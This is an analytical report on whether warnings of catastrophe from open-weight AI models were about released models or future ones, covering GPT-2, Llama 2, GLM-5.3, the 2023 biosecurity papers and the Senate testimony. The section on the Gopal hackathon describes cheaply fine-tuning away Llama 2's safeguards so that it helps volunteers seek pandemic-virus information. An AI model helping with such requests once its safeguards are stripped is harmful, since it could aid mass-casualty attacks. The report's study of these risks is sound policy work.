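# Whether warnings of catastrophe from open-weight AI models were about current models or future ones

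## What is an open-weight model, and what kinds of warning were made about it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2019, researchers, company heads, officials and campaigners have warned that publishing such models could lead to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Other researchers have doubted the evidence for these warnings. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly failed to establish how much open models add to dangers that exist without them.

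Some of the warnings were about a model that people could already download, and others were about models that nobody had built yet. Headlines can easily omit this difference, but it determines what later events can show about whether the warnings were right.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, and training adjusts them over a huge set of examples until the outputs are useful. GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights in its largest version. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in August 2026, has 753 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Training is the expensive part. Developing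 a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

Most people use AI through a website, an app, or software that sends requests through an API, which lets one program use another. The model stays on machines that the company controls, so the company can watch for abuse, filter requests, ban a customer, or change the model overnight. Someone who downloads the weights has their own copy of the model, and by default the developer can't see what they do with it.

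GLM-5.3 went from closed to open-weight within a fortnight. Z.ai introduced it on 14 August 2026 as part of a paid subscription and held back the weights because, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Until 28 August, Z.ai could cut off a customer who misused it. The weights went up that day on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Z.ai cannot cut off anyone who misuses a copy downloaded since.

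Someone who has the file may still be unable to run it. Cornelißen called the hardware hurdle for GLM-5.3 brutal and gave 217 GB as the minimum. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, concludes that the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. By that account, a lone teenager with a laptop is not the main risk, though people can also rent the hardware.

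Sources use different terms for open-weight models. Many writers call them "open source", though strictly that term also requires releasing the training code and, by most definitions, the data or a good description of it. Few of the well-known models meet that standard. Kapoor and colleagues say "open foundation models", and American officials have used the phrase "widely available model weights". These differences hardly matter for the warnings, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

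### Why nobody can take a release back

A company can switch off a service it regrets offering, but it cannot recall weights it has published. It can ask Hugging Face to delete the files, which will put off some casual users, but people who have already downloaded them can keep their copies and pass them on. In its 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

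*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model but cannot make anyone install it, and that people with the worst intentions have the most reason to keep the old one. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Licences do not stop a determined user either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

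Released weights cannot be recalled, but their use at scale is somewhat easier to restrict. Large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so, as the NTIA notes, takedown requests and other legal tools work better against them than against small ones. Users also get round the safeguards on closed models, and thieves might steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. But the developer of a closed model can respond to misuse after it starts.

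Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can never close a model once it is open. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. But in the meantime, researchers who need to inspect a model's insides, hospitals that cannot send data to outsiders, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect all go without.

### The releases

Eight releases come up repeatedly in the argument. The dates show when the full weights became public.

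- GPT-2, 5 November 2019: OpenAI published the largest version nine months after announcing it, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day.
- LLaMA, March 2023: Meta restricted the weights to approved researchers, and they leaked online.
- Llama 2, July 2023: Meta published the successor on purpose.
- DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed comparably with OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of tests.
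- Kimi K2, July 2025: this model from Moonshot AI, also Chinese, was among the leading open ones when gpt-oss appeared, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).
- gpt-oss, August 2025: OpenAI published a pair of models, its first open weights since GPT-2.
- GLM-5.2, June 2026: Z.ai's model was the most capable open one at cyberattack tasks when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).
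- GLM-5.3, 28 August 2026: Z.ai published the weights two weeks after launching the model as a service.

### What the warnings are about

In this report, "catastrophe" means mass death or the failure of functions on which a society depends, such as power, water or payments. It excludes fraud, harassment and ordinary crime, however much damage they do. Seger and colleagues use a similar term, "extreme risks", for "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions", which is a slightly lower threshold. The definition here is narrow because people already use open models for scams and fake sexual images, and a looser one would allow those harms to be counted as fulfilling a warning about pandemics.

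Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Researchers measure it by comparing the results of a group given the model with those of a group given, for example, only the internet. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, so a beginner may gain a lot from a model that helps a trained virologist very little.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. A model might give a beginner large uplift over a search engine, but its release might add almost no marginal risk if an equally able model has been available for download since last year. The NTIA's definition accounts for this by comparing a new open model with closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation.

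That last comparison can miss risk that builds up gradually. Bengio and colleagues observe that small increases can compound over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. The total can be an increase that nobody would have accepted in a single release. The NTIA itself says that the presence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model is considered dangerous to release. People warning about these models have described such levels in widely varying detail, and it is hard to test whether a model has reached one. As late as November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because the developer has fewer defences left after release.

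Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A near-frontier open model is one that trails the best closed models by months, not years, and recent estimates put the lag at months. The NTIA advised the US government to keep assessing this "lag time", according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can work with the strongest closed systems before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. The lag can also be used to give a rough date to warnings that had none. If a closed model crosses a threshold today and the lag holds at six months, an open model should cross it in about six months.

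### Four kinds of warning

The example sentences below are invented, to keep the categories apart from the question of who said what.

A claim about a released model is a claim that a named model, already available, makes catastrophe materially more likely. An example would be: "Anyone who downloads Model X tonight can start a pandemic that they could not have started yesterday." Researchers can test this without waiting for a pandemic. If beginners with Model X do far better at the relevant laboratory work than beginners without it, the claim gains a good deal of support. If they do no better, or if other downloadable models would have helped them just as much, it is wrong.

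A dated claim adds a forecast, such as "The open models of 2027 will be able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and publishing them will be disastrous." If the best open model at the end of 2027 lacks that ability, the claim is false, even if the ability arrives in 2029 and the warner was right about the danger. If the ability does arrive on time, someone still has to show that publishing the models made disaster likely.

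Without a date, the warning becomes an undated threshold claim: "If a model can plan and carry out an attack on a national power grid by itself, releasing its weights will lead to disaster." This is a conditional warning, meaning that a harm becomes likely if a condition is met. The condition is called the trigger, and here it is the release of an open-weight model above the threshold. The claim comes true if the trigger occurs and the harm follows. It looks false if the trigger occurs and attackers have had ample time and motive, but neither harm nor any measurable rise in danger appears. Events cannot test the claim until the trigger occurs. A vague threshold makes the claim even harder to test, because a warner can always reply that the real threshold is a little higher.

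The remaining kind of warning is about precedent or irreversibility rather than the abilities of the present model. For example, "Model Y is harmless, but publishing it will make it normal to publish the dangerous one, and nobody can take that one back." The claim about precedent predicts that later developers or lawmakers will follow the example of Model Y rather than decide each case afresh. OpenAI hoped for a similar influence in November 2019, when it offered the staged release of GPT-2 as a "test case" for developers of future powerful models. The claim about irreversibility is true, because no developer can recover or disable every copy of a published model. But it is just as true of a harmless model as of a lethal one, so it matters only alongside some other reason to think that the model, or its successor, could do great harm.

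### What a quiet year counts against

Suppose someone warns that a released model has a 20 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a sceptic thinks the chance is practically zero. A year then passes without a catastrophe. The sceptic was nearly certain of this outcome, while the person who gave the warning thought it 80 percent likely, so the evidence favours the sceptic's view by 1 to 0.8, or 1.25 to 1. This is weak evidence, but it accumulates, and after five such years the ratio is about three to one.

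Suppose instead that the warner's 20 percent applies only after an open model crosses some threshold, and that none has. Both people then expected a year without a catastrophe, so the ratio is one to one, and it stays there even after five or fifty such years. Years without a catastrophe are evidence against a warning about a released model, but not against a warning about a threshold that has no date and hasn't been crossed.

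A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a warning that gave catastrophe a low probability. If the warning put the probability at 1 percent per year, five years without one favour the sceptic by only about 1.05 to 1. For low-probability claims about released models, a careful uplift study provides far better evidence than waiting.

Both sides of the debate have blurred the distinction between current and future models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". That is right about more capable models still to come, but it goes too far as a defence of an alarming claim about a model already in circulation, because a year without such misuse is some evidence that the model is safe, though not much. The opposite mistake is to cite GPT-2, whose release had no great effect, as proof that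 warnings about open models in general are empty. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 over "malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), but its harmlessness is evidence mainly about GPT-2 itself. The NTIA said in 2024 that research on models already released gives relatively little support for conclusions about future ones. It added that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after the models in question are out.

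A single paper can make several kinds of claim. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that current models "arguably" fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks, that some models "likely to be developed in the near future" might be too dangerous to open, and that release is irreversible. The second claim is the central one, and it belongs with the undated warnings because "the near future" is not a date that anyone can check, though a strict reader might take it to mean within a few years. Sorting warnings by author or document would hide these differences, so it is better to sort them by individual claim.

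## What did the research papers of 2023 claim?

Readers can easily mistake the warnings about future models in two research papers from the autumn of 2023 for warnings about current ones. In September, Seger and colleagues published a paper on when developers should keep "highly capable" models closed. In October, Gopal and colleagues released a preprint whose revised title asks whether publishing the weights of "future large language models" will put pandemic agents within reach of many people. They had asked volunteers to seek help with a biological attack from Llama 2, which Meta had released in July.

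Both groups worried mainly about models that did not exist yet, but critics objected to how they argued. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), said the studies cited on biological weapons gave only "an illusion of evidence". Jeff Kaufman, in *Public Weights?* (2023), was friendlier. He works with some of the preprint's authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and he thought they had not decided which of two messages to send.

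### A threshold that models had "arguably" not passed

Seger and colleagues define a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoid the more common term "frontier model" because the frontier moves whenever a better model appears, while a model that can help with a biological weapon can still do so after better models overtake it. Their warning therefore depends on a model's abilities rather than its rank, so it can apply to open-weight models even though these usually trail the leaders.

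Seger and colleagues were less precise about the level itself. They cited other researchers' figures for the size of the harm, which were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To describe the model's abilities, they used a scale of safety levels that the American AI company Anthropic had recently published. Anthropic placed the best models of the time at level 2. A level 2 model might give out dangerous information, but the information would add little to what a search engine finds, or would be too unreliable to raise the risk much. A level 3 model would either show some ability to act on its own or "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with tools other than language models. Seger and colleagues wrote that their paper was mainly about level 3, and that it was prudent to expect such models in the near future.

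That sensibly defines the threshold largely in terms of uplift. It may also explain why the paper claimed only that current capabilities "arguably" fell short of the threshold. The paper relied largely on a company's judgement of its own models, and nobody had published a measurement that could replace that judgement.

Seger and colleagues said it was difficult to predict when more extreme risks would arise. The clearest date in their argument comes from Anthropic. After biosecurity experts had tested its Claude models, the company reported that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work in biology compared with the internet alone. It judged this effect "likely small today", but thought the danger could materialise "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", which meant 2025 or 2026. Seger and colleagues quoted this tentative estimate but did not adopt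 it as their own forecast.

On page 8, Seger and colleagues make the general recommendation that it is "prudent to assume that the next generation of foundation models could" be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. But in a footnote to their first recommendation, more than twenty pages later, they write: "Note that we do not claim that existing models are already too risky." They also decline to predict the risks of "the next generation of models". Their stated claim is only that developers need to assess the risks and must be willing to keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits.

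The two passages are compatible, since a family can insure its house in case it burns down this year without predicting a fire. But someone who read only page 8 would think the authors expected trouble from the next generation, while the footnote alone gives the impression that they had no view. The passages may reflect different opinions among the 22 people involved, as a notice on the first page warns that not every author endorses every claim.

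The footnote shows that Seger and colleagues did not claim that any released model was too dangerous to release. The sentence on page 8 is close to a claim with a date, but it could hardly turn out false, because it might have been prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous even if it had proved harmless. That leaves the undated threshold claim in their first recommendation, that certain models of this kind will be "too risky to open-source", at least when they first appear.

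Seger and colleagues were less careful in their discussion of misuse. As 1a3orn notes, they wrote that tests on Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk". Anthropic had called the current effect small and forecast a significant one. Even a commenter who broadly defended the paper found the paper's sentence misleading. Claude 2 was a closed model, so the sentence isn't about an open release, but a reader would naturally take it as a finding about a model already in use.

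### Seventeen volunteers and two copies of Llama 2

Gopal and colleagues ran their exercise as a hackathon. The 17 participants had college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology. The organisers asked them to find out how feasible it would be to obtain a particular pandemic virus as a weapon, and to make their pretended bad intentions obvious.

Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, the 70-billion-weight model in Meta's Llama 2 family. One had Meta's safeguards in place. The other, which the researchers called "Spicy", had extra training to remove those safeguards and further training on virology texts. Participants could use answers from either version to frame their next question, and could search the web for papers the chatbots suggested. The researchers had already worked out from published sources what information a person would need, and they scored the chat logs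 against a checklist of it.

The version with safeguards usually refused to help, but "Spicy" cooperated and gave some participants nearly all the key information. However, only 11 of the 17 followed the instructions closely, and nobody got enough information, though one participant came close. Kaufman says they had one hour, so some might have got further with a whole weekend.

When participants failed to get a key piece of information, the researchers questioned "Spicy" themselves to see whether it could have supplied it. From these tests, they reported that it could guide a user along the easiest path in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. One reader objected that anyone who can do that must already be something of an expert. This is a strong objection because the warning is mostly about non-experts. A beginner who cannot tell a correct instruction from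 an invented one may end up worse off than with a textbook.

No group worked without a model, so the exercise cannot measure uplift. The researchers knew that the information was available in scientific publications, because they had built their checklist from them, but they did not test how much of it similar volunteers could gather in the same time with only a search engine. "Spicy" may have helped a great deal, a little, or not at all, or it may even have wasted people's time. The researchers reported that participants lost a good deal of time to its invented facts and citations.

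The exercise shows that someone can cheaply turn a model that refuses dangerous requests into one that complies, which supports one part of the larger argument. Kaufman thought that the preprint demonstrated this "pretty well", and he concluded that better safety training will not help if anyone can download the weights and train it away. But the argument also depends on two claims that the exercise did not test. The first is that some future model will know enough, and be reliable enough, to make a real difference. The second is that would-be attackers are stopped by a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of laboratory skill, materials or intent.

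### How the word "future" got into the title

The first version of the preprint is dated 25 October 2023. An announcement followed on 30 October and a revised version on 1 November. The wording changed in one direction over those days.

| | Announcement, 30 October | Revision, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models named in the title | "large language models" | "future large language models" |
| What is "future" in the stated aim | "future malicious actors" | "more capable future models" |
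| Models whose release the conclusion is about | "advanced foundation models" | "future, more capable foundation models" |
| What their release would spread | "knowledge" | "capabilities" |

The announcement's statement of the study's aim refers to future attackers but doesn't specify whether the models are current or future. The word "advanced" doesn't settle this, because many readers in October 2023 would have called Llama 2 advanced. Someone who saw the title, learned that the test used Llama 2, and read that a version of the model gave some participants nearly all the key information could reasonably conclude that the warning was about Llama 2.

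The authors had made a claim about future models before critics attacked the one about current models. Their announcement included the sentence "Future models will be more capable." Before the revision appeared, one of the authors told a critic that the central claim was not that models like Llama 2 help people obtain biological weapons more than a search engine does. The author thought such models probably do, but was quite uncertain and much more concerned about later models. The author said the team was revising the preprint because the response had shown that they had not made this distinction clear enough.

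The revision is clearer but still inconsistent. In their discussion of the results, Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which free access does more harm than good, then added, "Future models will." This threshold claim has no date and is as unqualified as the first recommendation in Seger and colleagues. Yet Gopal and colleagues also wrote that "current - and especially future" models can help people quickly judge whether a harmful idea is feasible, and they treated it as already clear that people can tune very large models "in ways that can threaten millions of lives". That last claim is hard to reconcile with the statement that current models have arguably not crossed the threshold.

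In the revision, the authors also responded to criticism of the virology training. Critics of the first version had argued that if the researchers trained the model on openly available papers about viruses, they could hardly blame it for repeating what was in them. 1a3orn reports that the authors replied that the model had learned nothing from those papers and behaved much like one with only its safeguards removed. They reported no experiment comparing the two. 1a3orn added that if the reply was correct, it was good news for open models, because a developer could leave virology out of the original training and nobody could easily add it back by training the model on papers. But one failed attempt at cheap retraining does not show that a determined group would fail too.

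### The missing comparison

1a3orn was checking every citation on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues when the preprint by Gopal and colleagues came out, and added it to the list. The critique sets two tests for such evidence. The first is whether a model provides something people cannot easily get elsewhere, since otherwise it adds no danger. A chatbot's refusal to explain gunpowder makes nobody safer, because an encyclopedia explains it too. The second is whether missing information is a real obstacle. The main difficulty in building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium does more good than censoring physics books. If knowledge made up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect tutor could remove only that 0.1 percent.

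These tests are close to the idea of marginal risk, and the cited sources did badly on them. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statement was the best of the set, but the company had published a conclusion without the data behind it. Outsiders could not tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet as questioning the model. Another cited work was an essay on AI and biological misuse. Its author left open whether language models teach dangerous topics better than search engines, and called the risks "still largely speculative".

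Much of the rest led back to a single classroom exercise, described earlier in 2023 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology*. Students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots, some open and some closed, how to cause a pandemic, and got alarming answers. Other policy writers cited the paper even though no students tried the same task with a search engine and, according to 1a3orn, it did not discuss how much an untrained person could find online.

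Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 to support the idea that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. According to that report, the model had re-engineered some compounds that were already publicly available online. 1a3orn took this as evidence, if anything, that GPT-4 added nothing to what was already on the internet. A commenter replied that Seger and colleagues' sentence was about what later models could do, and that an ability in a current model is some reason to expect a greater one in later ones. The commenter is right about the sentence, but the citation doesn't show that GPT-4, or any successor, would do better than a search engine. A policymaker skimming the footnotes would probably assume that it does.

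Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people could find the same information with a search engine. They wrote that people use language models for things they could look up because the models are easier, and that ease affects what people do. 1a3orn responded by imagining a world in which nobody had invented Google search until 2020, and rewrote their paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The new version reads just as well, but few people would accept it as a reason to outlaw search engines. The parody shows that convenience alone isn't enough to justify a ban, though it doesn't show that convenience is harmless. A comparison group would have helped to measure the size of the effect.

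In a reply under 1a3orn's post, one of the preprint's authors conceded the critics' point, writing that a comparison with Google search would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed the idea and decided against it. The author agreed that without that comparison, a significant increase in risk from current open models "does not follow from the paper", but maintained that the main point, about later and less error-prone models, still stood. That point may well be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from the general trend in AI progress, because the exercise adds little.

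The author argued that a language model is useful as a cheap expert tutor rather than as a store of facts. Most questions newcomers ask in a biology laboratory are about which procedure to use or how to check that something worked, and a good model can answer those as a senior student would. The author then asked the doubters whether they would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research in the next three to ten years. This is a fair challenge, since knowledge that helps with cures often helps with weapons. 1a3orn replied that closed models also answer innocent laboratory questions, so a ban on open models would leave most of that help in place. Neither had evidence on whether such tutoring would remove the hardest step, and controlled trials came later.

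Kaufman also wanted the exercise repeated with a group that had no model. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but noted that a prediction market put the chance of that result at only 17 percent. In a comment under 1a3orn's post, he suggested why the published evidence might look too thin to justify the authors' confidence. People who work on biological risk often hold evidence that they think is too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic route for a beginner. He admitted that this secrecy makes errors hard to catch, since people can misread the examples they keep secret. 1a3orn answered that anyone who asks for laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence they do show. That seems right, and an exercise without a control group does not meet that standard.

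Nothing in either paper shows the intent to deceive that the word "propaganda" implies. 1a3orn pointed out that one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported most of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might have been paying for footnotes to support a conclusion already reached. An employee of another organisation it funded replied that they could recall only one case of it requesting a specific piece of work. Others pointed out that it had also funded research that played down AI's contribution to biological risk. 1a3orn later made the ending more tentative. Shared funding is a reason to check the work closely, as 1a3orn did, but propagandists would have had little reason to print that current models had arguably not reached the threshold.

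### Which models were they talking about?

1a3orn's original post described the paper by Seger and colleagues as an argument for banning powerful open models. Several commenters objected that the paper recommended no ban on existing models, and one quoted the footnote. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but then used the footnote to make a new criticism. 1a3orn argued that the paper's factual claims concern models "potentially indefinitely far in the future", but its policy advice is about things to start "soon or now". Read literally, the footnote makes the paper's first recommendation almost a tautology: do not release a model if the risks outweigh the benefits.

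The texts support much of this criticism. Seger and colleagues give no date of their own, and in the footnote they withdraw what they had implied on page 8 about the next generation. But "indefinitely" is an exaggeration, because "the near future" gives some indication of timing and the quotation from Anthropic gives a rough number of years. It is also reasonable to recommend a risk assessment without a forecast. Gopal and colleagues are open to the same criticism, because they give no date by which future models "will" cross the threshold, yet propose that developers who release weights should carry insurance against catastrophe.

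Another commenter complained that defenders of open models always assume the worry is that current systems are enough to cause significant biological risk. "Nobody serious is claiming this", the commenter wrote, adding that no policy document or paper claimed it either. Someone else replied that people who warn about AI switch between existing and future systems when it suits them. The example was from that same week, when someone who co-wrote the Llama 2 preprint asserted that its release had harmed everyone on Earth.

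That remark is an extreme claim about a released model. When a reader objected that nobody had yet been harmed, the author admitted to over-reacting but went on to compare the release to handing out kits for dirty nuclear bombs at a subway exit. The commenter who had written "nobody serious" then conceded that this was perhaps one serious person suggesting something of the kind. That commenter also complained about people on their own side who leave it unclear which models they mean.

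"Nobody serious" was therefore too strong, though only slightly if it refers only to formal claims about open models. Seger and colleagues explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the line, and one of them accepted that their study could not show otherwise. The looser statement that no paper made such claims about current systems is harder to defend. 1a3orn quotes an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The overview describes systems like ChatGPT, in the present tense, as able to give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens, and cites the classroom exercise as evidence. This warning was about a current system, though not an open release, since ChatGPT was closed.

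The charge of equivocating between current and future models fits the preprint by Gopal and colleagues better than the policy paper by Seger and colleagues. Seger and colleagues blurred the distinction in one sentence about Claude 2 but drew it explicitly in several other places. Gopal and colleagues left it out of their first title, built their exercise around a model that people could already download, and kept phrases about present danger even in the revision. Kaufman's description of the preprint seems the most accurate. He called it "undecided" between two messages. The first was that publishing weights is dangerous because other people can remove the safeguards. The second was that current models, once the safeguards are removed, already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic. He observed that asking the model some questions would have been enough to make the first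 point. Running a hackathon made sense only if Gopal and colleagues were also interested in the second.

Kaufman was more willing than either group to give rough dates for his fears. He thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2024, and unlikely that Meta would publish a model as good as GPT-4 that year. He expected "very good public models within a few years" that could give anyone with a good graphics card a "personal amoral virologist advisor". He would not have been surprised if Llama 2 gave attackers no help, but he thought it pretty likely that its successors would make a biological attack significantly easier within a few years. He wrote that if they made it easy enough, "some troll or committed zealot will go for it".

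## What did company heads, scientists and officials say?

Far more people heard the public warnings about open-weight models than read the research papers. Company heads, scientists and officials gave these warnings in interviews, hearings and press releases, and rarely said which models they meant. Most of the best-known warnings were about either future models or harms well short of catastrophe. A few, taken literally, compared models that people could already download to nuclear weapons.

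### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned about fake text and did not mention pandemics, power grids or mass death in its announcement. It wrote that people could use such systems to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It expected deception to become cheaper and thought the public would have to become more sceptical of text they found online.

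OpenAI was writing about a specific, finished model. It called its decision to withhold the full version an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped mainly to limit who did so at first and to gain time for a discussion about publication. In May 2019, it published a version with 345 million weights and judged the misuse risk "substantially lower" than that of the full model, but gave no figure for either.

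The press was less tentative. *OpenAI*, an appeal in The Gradient for the company to publish the model, described a flurry of coverage on how AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release".

That phrase leaves out most of what anyone judging the warning later would need. OpenAI had named the harms, but readers of the headlines had to imagine them. The headlines also omitted the company's doubts about its decision and presented a decision about one model as a verdict on AI research in general. Going by OpenAI's list, the GPT-2 warning was about spam and fake news, but the headlines make it look like a false alarm about something much worse.

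People still remember the GPT-2 warning as the headlines presented it. In April 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalled that people had discussed open-weight models as "extremely dangerous" when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. That fits the press coverage, but not what OpenAI wrote. Lambert (2026), in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, was closer to the original worry when he noted that many people had expected misinformation to make open text models unacceptable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

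### LLaMA, Llama 2 and a template for a bomb

After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. In the letter, available from the US Senate, they worried about the model's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing and harms".

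The senators were writing about a released model, LLaMA. If a user asked for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it. People had already used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The senators conceded that people had also misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing. They also acknowledged that open models could help researchers find and fix weaknesses. They concluded that companies could control closed models better "at least at this stage of technology's development".

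All of this was about crime and abuse rather than catastrophe. The senators came closest to describing a capability threshold when they asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model should not be public, for example because it was highly capable at particular tasks.

Meta released Llama 2 the following month. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who co-chaired a British government review of AI, told the BBC, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, that her worry about open source was how to regulate it, and asked whether the industry could be trusted to regulate itself. She then said, "It's a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb."

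Of the well-known warnings, Hall's comparison comes closest to calling a particular released model catastrophic, because a bomb template that anyone can download makes mass death more likely today. But she was talking about open-sourcing AI in general, she said "a bit like", and her subject was regulation. She didn't explain how anyone would kill people with Llama 2 or how likely that was. One co-writer of the Llama 2 preprint went further and claimed that the release had harmed everyone on Earth, but soon admitted to over-reacting.

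The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reported Hall's comparison in a more specific form, as a claim that "Meta's model" could not be regulated and was akin to a bomb template. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called this "complete hyperbole". He said "a lot of the existential warnings relate to models that don't currently exist", and that Meta's models were "far, far, far short" of those and in many ways "quite stupid".

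Clegg was right that many warnings were about future models, but this only partly answers Hall. He described future models that think for themselves and reproduce, whereas a bomb template is dangerous because of what people do with it. His more relevant reply, reported by MyJoyOnline, was that Meta's system couldn't generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon".

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in the Senate

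On 25 July 2023, a week after the release of Llama 2, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI regulation. They were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Hendrix (2023) published a lightly edited record of the hearing in *Transcript*.

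Amodei said that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and he said the AI tools of the day could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

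That was a warning about AI systems in general, including his own company's. When Blumenthal asked about open models near the end of the hearing, Amodei distinguished current models from future ones. He thought small and medium-sized open models were not seriously dangerous. Even for the most capable ones released so far, he said, "the risks are relatively limited", and he added that on a narrow reading "I'm not sure I have an objection". But he worried that if developers kept publishing ever larger models, "we could get to a very dangerous place".

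Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for "frontier models", the most capable ones, which open-weight models usually trail. He did not say how long open-weight models would take to reach the dangerous level after closed ones did, and he gave no figure for the "substantial risk". Earlier in the hearing, when Hawley asked what Congress should do, Amodei told him to "target" 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", as the deadline for having restraints in place. Without them, he said, "we're gonna have a really bad time".

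Blumenthal, the chairman, made the danger sound closer and more certain than Amodei did. He opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away and that it might be less, and he described the future as "here and now".

Bengio made the strictest demand about open models, but his reason was disinformation. When Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election, Bengio replied that people could take a model a company had released publicly and cheaply tune it to act as an internet troll or produce better deepfakes. He said one immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pre-trained large models".

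Bengio turned to catastrophe only later, when Blumenthal raised open source directly. As systems "become more capable", he said, attackers would no longer need much expertise in biological weapons or cybersecurity. He then repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton about whether anyone would allow nuclear bombs to be open source if they were software. The question implies that some software would be too dangerous to publish, but not that any existing model is. Bengio described dangerous code as a tiny minority of what people publish. He wanted the government to define what counts as a dangerous system, keep updating the definition, and make sure that developers evaluate future releases against it.

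This claim was about models that pass some threshold, but it gave no date and left the threshold for someone else to set. Bengio did not warn that the next large open model could cause a pandemic, though combining his demand about elections with his remark about biological weapons would give that impression.

Russell's comparison was about legal liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer bought several pounds and made a bomb, he said, a label telling customers not to put more than three ounces in one place would not excuse the company. He said developers who publish things that are "ripe for misuse" should start thinking about whether they would be liable too. He did not name a model or a level of ability. He had earlier proposed that the government force companies to recall systems that break certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological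 weapons. That proposal would be hard to apply to open weights, because nobody can recall them.

### The protest at Meta

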